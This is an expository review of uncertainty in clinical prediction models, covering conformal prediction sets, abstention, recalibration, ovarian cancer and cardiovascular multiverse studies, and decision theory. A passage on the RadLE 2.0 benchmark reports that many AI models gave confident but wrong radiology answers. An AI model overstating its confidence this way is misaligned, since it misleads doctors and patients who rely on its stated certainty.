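Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, examined this problem using microscope images of colon tissue. They trained a model on 10,000 images to recognise nine types of tissue, then calibrated it many times on small separate samples. With ten images per sample, 19% of the calibrations gave less than 85% coverage, almost exactly what the theory predicts. With 200 images per sample, almost none did.

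Kladny and colleagues argue that the usual guarantee presumes a fresh calibration set before each round of use, which they consider infeasible in a clinic. They worry that inexperienced users will think a handful of patients is enough for calibration because the theorem holds for any sample size. They are criticizing how people cite the theory, since its proponents had already described how coverage varies between calibration sets. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration patients because of this variation, and *Empirical Validation of Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Skin Lesions Classification* (2023) also advises using many.

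A developer with only 50 patients can reduce the risk of low coverage by choosing a stricter cutoff. The standard rule takes the 46th-lowest score, which leaves a 43% chance that the true coverage is below 90%. Taking the 49th-lowest reduces that chance to about 3%, but it also raises average coverage to 96% and makes the sets longer. Kladny and colleagues note that their criticism does not generally apply to related methods that directly control the chance of low coverage.

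When data are scarce, reserving even 50 patients for calibration can noticeably shrink the training set. Training on those patients would make the predicted risks more stable, whereas enlarging the calibration set would only make the coverage more predictable.

### Coverage for each group of patients

Average coverage can hide large differences between groups. Mehrtens and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which 95% of patients are white and 5% are Black. Coverage of 92% for white patients and 62% for Black patients would still average slightly more than 90%.

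In their experiment with seven types of skin lesion, the sets met the overall coverage target but covered ordinary moles more often than the target and every other type, including melanoma, less often. Moles were common and comparatively easy to classify, so their high coverage offset the misses on other types. A clinic would want the opposite pattern, because missing a melanoma is far more dangerous than adding an unnecessary diagnosis to the set for a mole.

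Developers can correct this by calibrating each group separately. When groups are defined by skin type or ethnicity, they calculate a cutoff for each group and apply the one for the new patient's group. When groups are defined by diagnosis, the new patient's group is unknown, so the software tests each possible diagnosis against its own cutoff. "Melanoma" enters the set if its score is no higher than the cutoff from calibration patients who had melanoma. In the heart attack example, a separate cutoff for patients who died would prevent the model from returning "survives" for everyone.

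Calibrating each group separately requires many patients. A random sample of 500 people from GUSTO-I would include about 35 deaths, so the coverage for deaths would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. With fewer than nine patients in a group, the 90% cutoff is beyond the highest score, and the only safe set contains every diagnosis. Six skin types, two sexes and seven diagnoses make 84 combinations, so calibrating with 1,000 patients in each would require 84,000 patients. Mehrtens and colleagues question whether a developer with that much data should use it for calibration instead of improving the model.

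Lu and colleagues calibrated separately for each of six skin types, from the lightest (type 1) to the darkest (type 6). At 90% coverage, their measure of the difference in coverage between skin types fell only from 0.026 to 0.024. The difference in the number of diagnoses per set, measured the same way, rose from 3.5 to 9.7. At 50% coverage, the difference in coverage fell further, from 0.059 to 0.045.

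Types 1 and 6 received the longest sets. Lu and colleagues suggest that type 1 had more malignant lesions, while type 6 made up only about 4% of the dataset. For a poorly represented group, a longer list reflects the model's uncertainty more accurately than a short list that too often omits the true diagnosis. However, a longer list is less helpful to the doctor, and calibration can't supply the missing training data.

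Calibrating by group still does not guarantee coverage for each individual. Coverage could be poor, for example, for patients with type 6 skin who are also elderly or have an unusual lesion. Angelopoulos and Bates note that no method can guarantee the chosen coverage for every set of patient characteristics without further assumptions.

### When a model withholds its prediction

Abstention goes further than a long list of diagnoses because the model gives no prediction when its uncertainty exceeds a limit. Two of the four clinicians Lu and colleagues interviewed suggested that software should not show low-confidence predictions in some situations.

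The simplest rule for deciding when to answer uses the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its most likely diagnosis. If a right answer has benefit G and a wrong one does harm L, compared with giving no answer, answering is worthwhile when the probability of being right is above L / (L + G). For example, if a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 90%.

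That calculation assumes the confidence is accurate. An overconfident model would answer for many patients it should have left to a doctor. The developer can avoid this by choosing the cutoff based on the error rate in held-out patients.

Suppose 1,000 patients fall into three groups. The model is 98% accurate for 600 of them, 90% accurate for 200 and 60% accurate for the remaining 200, and its confidence scores correctly separate the groups. The table shows what happens as the developer raises the cutoff.

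| Patients withheld | Patients answered | Errors among those answered | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 112 | 11.2% |
| 200 | 800 | 32 | 4.0% |
| 400 | 600 | 12 | 2.0% |

Papers on abstention use "coverage" to mean the share of patients for whom the model gives an answer, which differs from the coverage of a prediction set. An error rate means little without this share, because almost any model can look accurate if it answers only the easiest cases. Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, reports that chest X-ray models reduced classification errors by up to a third when they could abstain. The models abstained separately for each abnormality, so a model could report on one finding in an image and leave another to the radiologist.

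Patients for whom the model withholds a prediction still need a diagnosis, and the model's error rate omits any mistakes that doctors make on them. In the example, the model would have made 80 errors among the 200 hardest patients. If doctors misdiagnose 30% of them, the total for all 1,000 patients falls from 112 errors to 92. If doctors misdiagnose 40%, as the model would have, the total is still 112, and the doctors have 200 more cases to review. Withholding predictions for the next 200 patients reduces total errors only if doctors misdiagnose fewer than 10% of them.

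Abstention can save work even when most cases have to go to a specialist. One of Lu and colleagues' interviewees described an emergency doctor with 20 patients waiting for a radiologist. If software identified three as very unlikely to have any abnormality, the doctor might feel comfortable sending those three home after a quick look at the images. The other 17 would still wait for the radiologist.

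Some researchers have used prediction sets as an abstention rule, accepting a prediction only when the set contains a single diagnosis. Mehrtens and colleagues consider this a misuse, because the coverage guarantee applies to all the sets together and not to the small ones separately. A model with a yes/no output could reach 90% coverage by returning both labels for 90% of patients and a single wrong label for the other 10%, in which case every prediction the rule accepted would be wrong. In their experiments, single-label sets were more accurate than average, but only because neural networks tend to be more accurate when their confidence is high.

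They recommend selective classification, which sets a confidence cutoff to achieve a chosen accuracy among the patients who get an answer. The developer also chooses how large a chance of missing that accuracy to accept, which accounts for the possibility of an unlucky calibration set. When the cutoff is very strict, few calibration patients remain above it, and the accuracy that the method can guarantee starts to fall. In the pathology experiment, 10,000 calibration images supported a higher guaranteed accuracy than 1,000 did.

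Confidence, however, mostly measures chance in the outcome. A rule based on confidence withholds a well-supported risk of 0.5 but accepts a risk of 0.03 based on very few similar patients. Detecting that the second prediction is poorly supported requires an uncertainty interval. For example, a model could abstain whenever the interval includes the decision threshold. In Fanconi and colleagues' chemotherapy study, this rule would have left the decision to doctors for 46% of patients.

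### Stated confidence in language models

General-purpose language models can now generate a diagnosis from an X-ray, along with a confidence level. That confidence level is part of the generated text, and nothing in the procedure ensures that it matches how often the model is right.

RadLE 2.0, short for "Radiology's Last Exam", tests whether AI models decline to answer when they are unsure. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India (unrelated to the CRASH head injury calculator) gave 200 cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. Each model had to rate its confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a highly confident correct answer earned full points, a highly confident wrong one lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero.

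The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Someone who answered every case with full confidence and got 75% of them right would score 1,000. The figures published by July 2026 are summary scores, and the lab has announced a full paper that will classify the errors.

The models were much closer to the radiologists in accuracy alone. In the lab's first test, which had 50 difficult cases, radiologists were right 83% of the time and GPT-5 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% for the new Gemini model and 45% for trainees. In RadLE 2.0, the same model was the most accurate of the 16 and came close to the expert panel, but it did not have the highest score once confidence counted. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising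 which cases to hand over to a radiologist.

The research team says several models would have scored much higher if they had answered "I don't know" more often. The scoring is fairly lenient about wrong answers, because a wrong answer loses only as many points as a right one gains. A model therefore gains on average by answering any case it has more than a 50% chance of getting right. A hospital that considered a confident misdiagnosis nine times as harmful as a correct answer was helpful would want the model to answer only when that chance was above 90%.

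A hospital could also calibrate a language model's stated confidence on its own cases, because conformal prediction and selective classification work with any score. If answers with a confidence of 4 were right only 70% of the time, the hospital would learn this and could set its rules accordingly. But a five-level scale allows only a few cutoffs, and no cutoff helps if right and wrong answers get the same rating. Many of the open-weight and specialised medical models in RadLE 2.0 attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

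## What the intervals leave out

Prediction sets can lose their coverage when a hospital's patients differ from the calibration patients. Uncertainty intervals have a similar weakness, because bootstrapping retrains the model on resamples of the same records, with the same measurements and usually the same type of model. The interval shows how much a patient's estimated risk would vary if all of these were right, and it doesn't widen when one of them is wrong.

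### Three sources of uncertainty

Barreñada and colleagues identify two kinds of uncertainty about a patient's risk besides estimation uncertainty, which comes from the limited training sample. Model uncertainty comes from the developer's choices, such as whether to use a regression or a random forest, which predictors to consider, and whether to treat the effect of age as a straight line or a curve. Applicability uncertainty comes from differences between the training data and the place where doctors use the model. Hospitals may measure the predictors or the outcome differently, or see different patients.

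Differences in measurement can be hard to notice. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 40 clinicians examined 2,407 women with ovarian tumours. About 20% of the variation in recorded hormonal therapy use came from which clinician had asked, and a later survey found that the clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. The paper also describes a neural network that predicted hip fractures from X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture images matched on patient characteristics and on hospital details such as the scanner model, the AUROC fell to 0.52, hardly better than chance. The network had apparently learned which patients and scanners went with fractures, and those patterns may not hold at another hospital.

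Populations differ between places and change over time. In one study, 26% of ovarian tumours were malignant at specialist cancer centres and 10% at other hospitals. EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, gave British and Irish patients an average risk of 5.6% in 2001, when 4.1% died. By 2011 its average estimate had risen to 7.6%, while mortality had fallen to 2.8%.

The usual intervals capture only estimation uncertainty, which comes from having a limited sample of patients. The bootstrap, the covariance matrix and the Bayesian posterior all take the chosen model and the recorded data as given. If a laboratory's test for CA125, a blood protein that ovarian cancer can raise, reads 10% too high in the development dataset, the same error will be in every bootstrap sample. Repeating the selection of predictors in each sample adds some model uncertainty, but not the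 effect of choices that the developer made only once.

### The ovarian cancer study

Barreñada and colleagues measured how much this omits. They used the records of 1,122 women who had surgery for an ovarian tumour at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, and set aside 100 of them as a fixed test group. Their preferred model was a logistic regression with six predictors: age, the tumour's largest diameter, its proportion of solid tissue, CA125, whether both ovaries had tumours, and whether the tumour had small outgrowths with blood flow. They then varied three things:

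- **The model, in 33 ways.** There were 27 logistic regressions, which differed in how they handled continuous predictors, predictor selection and penalisation, and six models built from decision trees.
- **The data, in six ways.** They combined two definitions of tumour size with three methods of dealing with missing CA125 values.
- **The population, in three ways.** The training patients came from Leuven, Rome or Malmö.

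Together these make 594 scenarios (33 × 6 × 3). For each scenario, the researchers drew 100 random samples and trained a model on each, which gave 59,400 models. They repeated this for three training sizes. No hospital had enough patients for the larger sizes, so they used software to generate 100,000 synthetic patients resembling each hospital's real ones. For each woman in the test group, they recorded the range containing the middle 95% of her estimated risks. They also counted how many models disagreed with the majority about whether her risk reached the 0.1 threshold for surgery.

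| Training patients | Average range, new samples only | Average range, all sources | Models in the minority, new samples only | Models in the minority, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 1% | 11% |

Sampling alone produced a range almost half as wide as the full one with 400 patients, slightly more than the standard minimum for this model, but only a tenth as wide with 10,000. For one woman, the full range at 10,000 patients still covered nearly the whole scale from 0 to 1. The average AUROC was 0.92 or 0.93 in every row of the table, so it did not reflect how wide the ranges were.

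No single source explains the gap. At 10,000 patients, changing only the type of model and its settings gave an average range of 0.18. For the preferred logistic regression, changing only the hospital gave 0.11, and changing only the data handling gave 0.09. Estimation uncertainty was still 0.17 for the random forest and 0.14 for boosted trees, so 10,000 patients were not enough to make these tree-based models stable.

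The synthetic data are a weakness, although a repeat with real patients at the smallest training size also gave an average range of 0.46. Synthetic patients copy any chance peculiarities of the thousand or so real patients from each hospital. By a rough calculation, chance alone would make three regressions trained on that many patients differ by about 0.06. Some of the apparent difference between hospitals may therefore be estimation uncertainty that more synthetic patients cannot remove.

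Barreñada and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not specify a protocol in advance and that cancer was common in their data, which widens the ranges compared with a rare outcome. They still think the study probably understates the full uncertainty, because they never changed the six predictors, tried fewer variants of the tree-based models, and could vary the measurements only in ways that existing records allowed.

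### Narrow intervals from large datasets

With a large dataset, an interval can be very narrow but centred on the wrong risk, so it can itself be overconfident.

Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, used the records of almost 3.9 million British patients to model ten-year cardiovascular risk. Their first model had the same predictors as QRISK2, which British doctors were using to decide who should get statins. For women with an estimated risk of 9% to 10%, the average 95% confidence interval ran from 9.1% to 9.9%. The researchers then added more predictors in steps, including alcohol abuse, anxiety, region and the calendar year, and finally replaced the average values that QRISK fills in for missing measurements with more realistic ones. Afterwards, the middle 95% of the same women had estimated risks between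 4.4% and 16.3%. That range is about 15 times as wide as the confidence interval, yet the models' AUROC, adapted for outcomes over time, rose only from 0.86 to 0.87.

Some of this spread is justified, because a model with more information about a woman can estimate her risk differently. But a model that leaves out the calendar year overestimates risk for current patients, because it averages over a period in which cardiovascular disease became about 4% less common each year. Pate and colleagues applied the first and last models to patients registered in 2016. Of those above the 10% threshold for statins under the first model, 57% fell below it under the last, which would amount to 3.8 million people in England. The original confidence intervals were far too narrow to reflect a change of that size.

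### Should weaker models count?

The average range of 0.39 in the ovarian cancer study partly reflects poor modelling. Some of the regressions split each continuous predictor at its median, which statisticians advise against because it treats a 55-year-old like an 85-year-old. One method filled in missing CA125 values with the median for women with the same diagnosis, but a doctor would not know a new patient's diagnosis. Among models that differed only in data handling, AUROCs reached 0.98, which suggests that the diagnosis leaked into some of the predictors.

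Individual models differed widely in quality, which the average AUROC does not show. At 10,000 patients, their AUROCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.98. Their relative utility, a measure of how much they would improve decisions about surgery, ranged from −1.5 to 0.84. A perfect model scores 1 and a model that does no better than the best policy of treating everyone alike scores 0, so the models that scored below 0 would have done harm.

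The result also depends on which scenarios the researchers included. They weighted all 594 equally, but the scenarios are not a random sample of the models other teams might build. Adding more poor variants would have widened the range. Unlike a 95% confidence interval, the range has no stated chance of containing the patient's risk.

In *A traveler's guide to the multiverse*, written for psychologists, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) decide which alternatives belong together by separating choices whose options are equivalent in principle, choices where one option is better, and choices where nobody knows whether one is better. Splitting a continuous predictor at its median is clearly worse than fitting a curve to it. For a woman treated in Leuven, training data from Leuven are also preferable to data from Rome, so including the Rome models answers the different question of how far her estimated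 risk could change if her hospital used a model from elsewhere. The choice between a well-tuned regression and well-tuned boosted trees is harder to settle in advance.

Comparing only the better models reduces the variation but does not remove it. The 27 types of logistic regression trained on 10,000 Leuven patients all had AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.93 and positive relative utility. Their average range was 0.11, much less than 0.39 but nearly three times the 0.04 from sampling alone.

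Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, used a stricter test of quality. They trained 50 neural networks for each of 20 combinations of medical image collection and network type, changing only the random starting weights of the last layer. All but two of these 1,000 networks were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best network in their group. Yet networks in the same group disagreed on between 1.2% and 50% of images, depending on the group. The 50% figure came from breast ultrasound, where the evidence that the networks were equally good is weak. In one ultrasound group, accuracies differed by up to 16 percentage points, and there were too few test images to show that this was more than chance.

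A larger network raised average accuracy on the ultrasound images from 84.7% to 89.1% and increased the share of images on which all 50 models agreed by 12.8 percentage points, so some of the disagreement between models is avoidable. The figure of 0.39 is too pessimistic for a carefully built regression used in the hospital that supplied its training data. But patients usually get an estimate from a single published model, often one from another hospital, which is why Barreñada and colleagues count the varying skill of researchers as a source of uncertainty. They still think a model can be worth using if it benefits patients as a whole.

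### Testing the model on local patients

Developers cannot try every model that another team might have built, but a hospital can check the model it plans to use by comparing estimated risks with actual outcomes in its own patients. This comparison can expose errors from the training sample, the modelling choices or the change of setting, even if nobody can tell which of these caused the errors.

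The main tool for checking calibration is the calibration curve, which plots observed frequency against estimated risk. A perfectly calibrated model's curve lies on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Each patient's outcome is either 0 or 1, so researchers fit a smooth curve to the outcomes to estimate the frequency at each level of estimated risk. A 95% confidence band shows how precisely the evaluation dataset determines that frequency.

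Many researchers instead divide patients into ten groups and plot only the averages. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, show that this can hide large errors. In their test of a heart attack model, nine of the ten groups had estimated risks below 0.2, and the tenth averaged about 0.4. The full curve showed that the model greatly overestimated the higher risks, with the largest errors above 0.4, where there was no group average.

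Their other example is the breast cancer model for which an estimated risk of 0.2 corresponded to an actual risk of about 0.25 to 0.45. The researchers trained it on 1,546 patients in Rotterdam and tested it on 686 in Germany, 299 of whom had a recurrence or died. Riley and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that chance could explain why the band did not include 0.2, but the other results point to miscalibration. The model underestimated risk across most of the range, and the observed risk at five years was 1.27 times the estimated risk (95% interval 1.22 to 1.32). The calibration slope was 1.10, so the main problem was the overall level of the risks rather than their spread.

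The band of 0.25 to 0.45 describes a group rather than any one patient, because patients with very different characteristics can have the same estimated risk of 0.2. Suppose half of them have an actual risk of 0.2 and the other half 0.5. The band contains the whole group's frequency of 0.35, but no patient's own risk lies inside it. Data from more patients would only narrow the band around 0.35.

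Separate calibration curves for different age or ethnic groups would reveal the problem if the two halves differed in age or ethnicity. But each curve would use data from fewer patients, so its confidence band would be wider.

### Recalibration and its limits

If the calibration curve lies away from the diagonal, the hospital can recalibrate the model by adjusting its risk estimates to fit local outcomes. For EuroSCORE in 2011, multiplying every patient's odds of death by about 0.35 would lower the average estimate from 7.6% to roughly the observed 2.8%. An estimate of 20% would become about 8%.

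*Incorporation of clinical and biological factors improves prognostication* reports the recalibration of a breast cancer survival model. The model's survival estimates were much too low in 29,727 later patients, but they agreed well with observed survival after recalibration. The researchers checked the recalibrated model on the same patients they had used to adjust it, so some of that agreement was guaranteed.

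A model's success in one place is weak evidence that it will succeed in another. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of death from COVID-19 that researchers tested in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. On average, the number of deaths was 0.65 times what the model predicted. In a new group, that ratio could plausibly range from 0.23 to 1.89, so the model might predict about four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many. *Explainable Multimodal Machine Learning Predicts 90-Day Treatment Failure in Older Patients*, a study of pelvic fractures at five hospitals, found that calibration varied by hospital and by year of treatment.

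A local test needs enough patients to be conclusive, and Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 with the rarer outcome. At a mortality of 2.8%, a heart surgery unit would need about 3,600 operations to observe 100 deaths. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* reports a model that was well calibrated everywhere except at the two hospitals with the fewest patients, where it is hard to tell whether the model performs badly or the result is due to chance.

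Local results also go out of date, so Van Calster and colleagues recommend monitoring a model after it is introduced and updating it when necessary. But using the model can change the outcomes. If doctors successfully treat the patients it identifies as high-risk, fewer of them will have the outcome, and the model will seem to overestimate their risk. Recalibrating the model to those outcomes would lower the predicted risks of patients who benefit from treatment, and doctors might then stop treating them.

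## Whether an interval should change a decision or be shown to a patient

Even an interval that covered every source of uncertainty might not help a doctor choose a treatment. If the only options are to act now or not to act, decision theory implies that the best choice depends on the mean of the patient's plausible risks, not on their spread.

### Why only the mean counts

Consider a man deciding whether to have a prostate biopsy. Let B be the benefit of a biopsy if he has cancer, and H the harm of one if he doesn't. If his risk of cancer is p, his expected gain from a biopsy is

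pB − (1 − p)H

The gain is positive when p is above H / (B + H), which is his decision threshold. A threshold of 0.05 means he considers finding a cancer worth 19 unnecessary biopsies. If H is 1, then B is 19 and the gain is 20p − 1.

Now suppose his risk is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.07. The gain is −0.8 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, which averages to −0.2. A man who knows his risk is exactly 0.04 also has an expected gain of −0.2, so neither man should have the biopsy. The gain is a straight-line function of p, so its average always equals the gain at the average risk. *Progression to the mean* (Sadatsafavi and Riley, 2026) derives the general rule, which is to treat when the mean of the patient's uncertainty distribution is at or above the threshold.

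*Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (2026) describes a decision as ambiguous when the interval spans the threshold. Riley and colleagues suggest calculating how much of the distribution lies on each side, and say that a split of 60% to 40% might be inconclusive. But choosing the side with the larger share can be wrong. If there is a 60% chance that the man's risk is 0.03 and a 40% chance that it is 0.10, his risk is probably below the threshold, but the mean is 0.058, which is above it, so he should have the biopsy.

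Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, give the example of a statistician who has to catch a train. In the available data, one bus reaches the station on time 70% of the time and another 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The statistician should still take the first bus, because they have to take one and nothing favours the second.

### When the mean differs from the fitted risk

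The rule requires the mean of the uncertainty distribution, but most models report a fitted risk, calculated from a single set of coefficients. Riley and colleagues describe a man whose fitted risk of prostate cancer is 0.051, just above his biopsy threshold of 0.05. The mean of his bootstrap risk distribution is 0.047, so under the rule he should not have the biopsy. They expect such reversals mainly in people whose risk is close to the threshold and whose distribution is heavily skewed.

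Averaging usually moves a low risk in the opposite direction, towards 0.5. If a fitted risk is 0.05 and the log odds could be wrong by 1 in either direction, the two possible risks are 0.019 and 0.125, and their average is 0.072. For a logistic regression, Sadatsafavi and Riley recommend a simple approximation:

mean risk ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−z/k)), where k = √(1 + 0.39 × SE(z)²)

A patient with a fitted risk of 0.24 and an SE(z) of 0.65 has a mean risk of about 0.26. Software that already calculates an interval from the covariance matrix can also calculate the mean risk with almost no extra work.

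In the prostate example, the bootstrap mean (0.047) is lower than the fitted risk (0.051) because the bootstrap risks are centred lower, with a median of 0.043. With a similar spread around 0.051, their mean would be about 0.055 and the man should have the biopsy. The bootstrap risks may be centred lower because each bootstrap model overfits its own sample, which pushes low risks even lower. If so, the bootstrap mean adds to the original model's overconfidence. The example shows that averaging can change a decision, but not that 0.047 is closer to the truth than 0.051.

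Sadatsafavi and Riley give another example, a 61-year-old heart attack patient called Sam. They trained several models on 500 patients, 27 of whom had died. Ordinary logistic regression gave Sam a fitted risk of 0.032 and a mean of 0.036. Firth's correction raised these to 0.036 and 0.040, and ridge regression gave a fitted risk of 0.050. If the treatment threshold were 0.04, the choice of shrinkage method would affect Sam's treatment at least as much as the choice between the fitted risk and the mean.

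Across many patients, using the mean instead of the fitted risk gave modest improvements. In samples of 250 heart attack patients, with Firth's correction and a 2% threshold, it improved decisions as much as adding 77 patients to the training data would have. The benefit shrank as the samples grew. In simulated data, the mean did slightly worse than the fitted risk at the highest of three thresholds. In small samples, the mean improved the calibration slope but made the average predicted risk slightly too high, because the outcomes were uncommon and averaging raises low risks.

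The mean of the usual bootstrap distribution also leaves out model and applicability uncertainty, which were the main sources of uncertainty in the ovarian cancer study when the training sample was large.

### What more information is worth

The argument for using only the mean assumes that the man has to decide now. If he can first find out more about his risk, the spread of plausible risks can matter. Take again the man whose risk is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.07. Without further information he should decline the biopsy, which gives a gain of 0. If he could learn which risk was correct, he would decline at 0.01, for a gain of 0, and accept at 0.07, for a gain of 0.4. The average is 0.2, so the information is worth 0.2, or a fifth of the harm of an unnecessary biopsy. This is the expected value of perfect information:

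EVPI = average of max(0, gain) − max(0, average gain)

If his risk were equally likely to be 0.035 or 0.045, the mean would still be 0.04, but he would decline the biopsy in either case, so learning which was correct would have no value. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* states that information has value only if it changes the decision. A very wide interval can therefore be harmless if it lies entirely on one side of the threshold.

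In this example, the man would learn his risk given the predictors already in the model. That would take a better model, usually one trained on more patients, and he can seldom wait for it. A scan would instead provide information about whether he has cancer. Of 100 men like him, four have cancer on average, whether all of them have a risk of 0.04 or half have a risk of 0.01 and half 0.07. In both cases, a perfect scan would find those four cancers and avoid all the unnecessary biopsies, for a gain of 4 × 19 = 76, or 0.76 per man. An imperfect scan would be worth less, but its value would still depend only on the mean risk, as long as its accuracy did not vary with the man's underlying risk.

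The mean risk determines who should have a test of fixed accuracy, whatever the width of the interval. This limits the common recommendation to gather more information when a patient's risk is uncertain. Riley and colleagues suggest that an inconclusive distribution might justify doing so before acting, and Sadatsafavi and Riley propose using value of information to identify patients who need a more definitive test. The interval's width is more useful for deciding whether to consult another model or train a better one.

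Vickers and colleagues likewise think uncertainty should guide research. They measure a model's net benefit, which is the proportion of patients it correctly selects for treatment minus a penalty for those it selects unnecessarily. In one hypothetical example, researchers test a model for high-grade prostate cancer on 600 men. At a 10% threshold, using the model would be equivalent to sparing nine men in 100 a biopsy without missing any more cancers, but the 95% confidence interval for the improvement over biopsying everyone just includes zero. A hospital that insisted on statistical significance would continue to biopsy everyone, even though the model is the better choice on the best available evidence. Vickers and colleagues would use the model and, if the interval included a clear possibility of harm, collect more data while using it.

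Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, calculate what better risk estimates would be worth across all the patients a model serves. They build many bootstrap models and assume in turn that each gives the correct risks. They then compare the net benefit of treating patients according to those risks with that of following the original model, treating everyone or treating no one.

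They applied this to a lasso model trained on 1,000 heart attack patients from GUSTO-I, with a treatment threshold of 2%. The net benefit was 0.0478 for treating everyone, 0.0484 for using the model and 0.0489 for using the correct risks. The EVPI is the difference between the last two, 0.0005, which is equivalent to correctly treating five more patients per 10,000 who would otherwise die, with no additional unnecessary treatment. This is small in absolute terms, but the model gained only 0.0006 over treating everyone. In typical samples of 250 patients, the model was no better than treating everyone or no one, although using the correct risks would have been better. With all 40,830 patients, the EVPI was below 0.00001.

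A developer can use these figures to decide whether to test a model on new patients or first retrain it on a larger sample. Sadatsafavi and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is substantial when using the correct risks would provide about twice the gain of using the model. However, their calculation assumes that the form of the model is right, and they advise caution with machine learning. The calculation also leaves out differences between the development dataset and the setting where the model is used.

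In *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to evaluation studies. They ask how much a study of a given size would improve the choice between using the model, treating everyone and treating no one. For a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with COVID-19, meeting this criterion required far fewer patients than estimating calibration precisely. A study can therefore be large enough to show that a model is worth using but too small to show how accurate its predicted risks are.

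The principle that a decision-maker should adopt the best option now and consider research separately assumes that the decision-maker is neutral about risk and can reverse the decision at no cost. Sadatsafavi and colleagues (2022) point out that patients and doctors tend to be risk-averse, and that updating guidelines and building a model into electronic records costs money that a hospital cannot recover if it later abandons the model. A hospital may therefore reasonably wait for better evidence even when a model has the highest expected benefit.

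### Five reasons to report uncertainty

Riley and colleagues accept that a single estimate may guide the decision, but still want models to report uncertainty. They give five reasons:

1. An interval gives a more complete picture than a single number, because it exposes instability.
2. It helps doctors, health organisations and policymakers decide whether to use a model and whether they need more research.
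3. It helps reviewers, editors and regulators appraise a model, and they should flag very uncertain risks as a sign of a high risk of bias.
4. It can reveal that a model is less reliable for some groups, particularly those with few patients in the development dataset.
5. It lets a doctor answer a patient who asks how sure the estimate is.

The argument from expected utility does not undermine most of these reasons. Choosing a model for a hospital or funding a larger study is a different decision from choosing one patient's treatment, and usually leaves time to collect more data. But reviewers and hospitals do not need an interval beside every patient's risk. An instability plot in the published paper, with separate results for important groups, would give them much of what they need. Only the last reason clearly requires an interval for the patient in the consultation.

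### Benefit on average and uncertainty for individuals

Barreñada and colleagues argue that doctors are justified in using a model whose risk estimates for individual patients are very uncertain, if using it benefits patients as a whole. Two models can be equally useful across a population even when a particular patient would be treated under only one of them. If doctors insisted on a trustworthy risk estimate for every patient, they would have to reject models that improve care.

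The argument is sound for choosing between using a model for everyone and not using it at all. But an average benefit can hide harm to some patients. A model might improve decisions for 95 patients in 100 and worsen decisions for the other five, who might all belong to a group that was rare in the development dataset. If wide intervals identify those five in advance, a hospital can get better results by using the model only for the other 95 than by using it for everyone.

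Barreñada and colleagues suggest such a minimum, under which a model would give no prediction when the effective sample size is below 10 patients. This rule is lenient, since the patient with a risk of 0.24 and an interval from 0.08 to 0.53 has an effective sample size of about 13 and would still receive a prediction. They also say that doctors should acknowledge the uncertainty when discussing risks and treatments with patients, and that models should inform decisions rather than dictate them.

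### What to tell patients

Researchers disagree about whether clinicians should discuss the uncertainty around an individual's predicted risk with the patient. Riley and colleagues cite a review of web-based cancer prognosis tools by Harrison, Han and colleagues (2019) as evidence of the inconsistency and debate. In favour of presenting uncertainty, they cite Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues (2023), who argue in their title that clinical AI tools "must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient", and Kompa, Snoek and Beam's *Second opinion needed* (2021). They cite Kattan's *Doc, what are my chances?* (2011) and a textbook by Gerds and Kattan (2021) for the objection that a range around the risk may complicate the conversation unnecessarily.

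There is also an ethical argument for disclosing uncertainty, since patients who hear only a single number may think it is more precise and more personal than it is. Engelhardt, Pieterse and colleagues point out in *Disclosing the Uncertainty Associated with Prognostic Estimates in Breast Cancer* that the probabilities doctors present in consultations carry both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

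Patient groups consulted by Riley and colleagues generally wanted to know how uncertain a prediction was. One group was part of STANDING Together, a project on diversity in health data, and another represented people with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer. A member of the Ewing sarcoma group recalled a consultant giving a patient a 70% chance of survival, and wondered how reliable that figure was. The member thought an interval might have led to different treatment, and called it "ethically mandatory" to make patients aware of a model's uncertainty. However, an interval around the chance of survival would not by itself show whether another treatment was better.

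These views come from people who volunteered to advise researchers and who may want more information than most patients do. The same member acknowledged that some people would not want an interval and asked whether it would matter if only one treatment was available.

The International Patient Decision Aids Standards collaboration advises on materials that help patients choose between treatments. In guidance quoted by Riley and colleagues, it warns that uncertainty may be "psychologically aversive and difficult to understand" and that the best way to communicate it is still unknown. Politi, Han and Col concluded in a 2007 review that people's responses to uncertainty may depend on their characteristics and values, and on how doctors present it.

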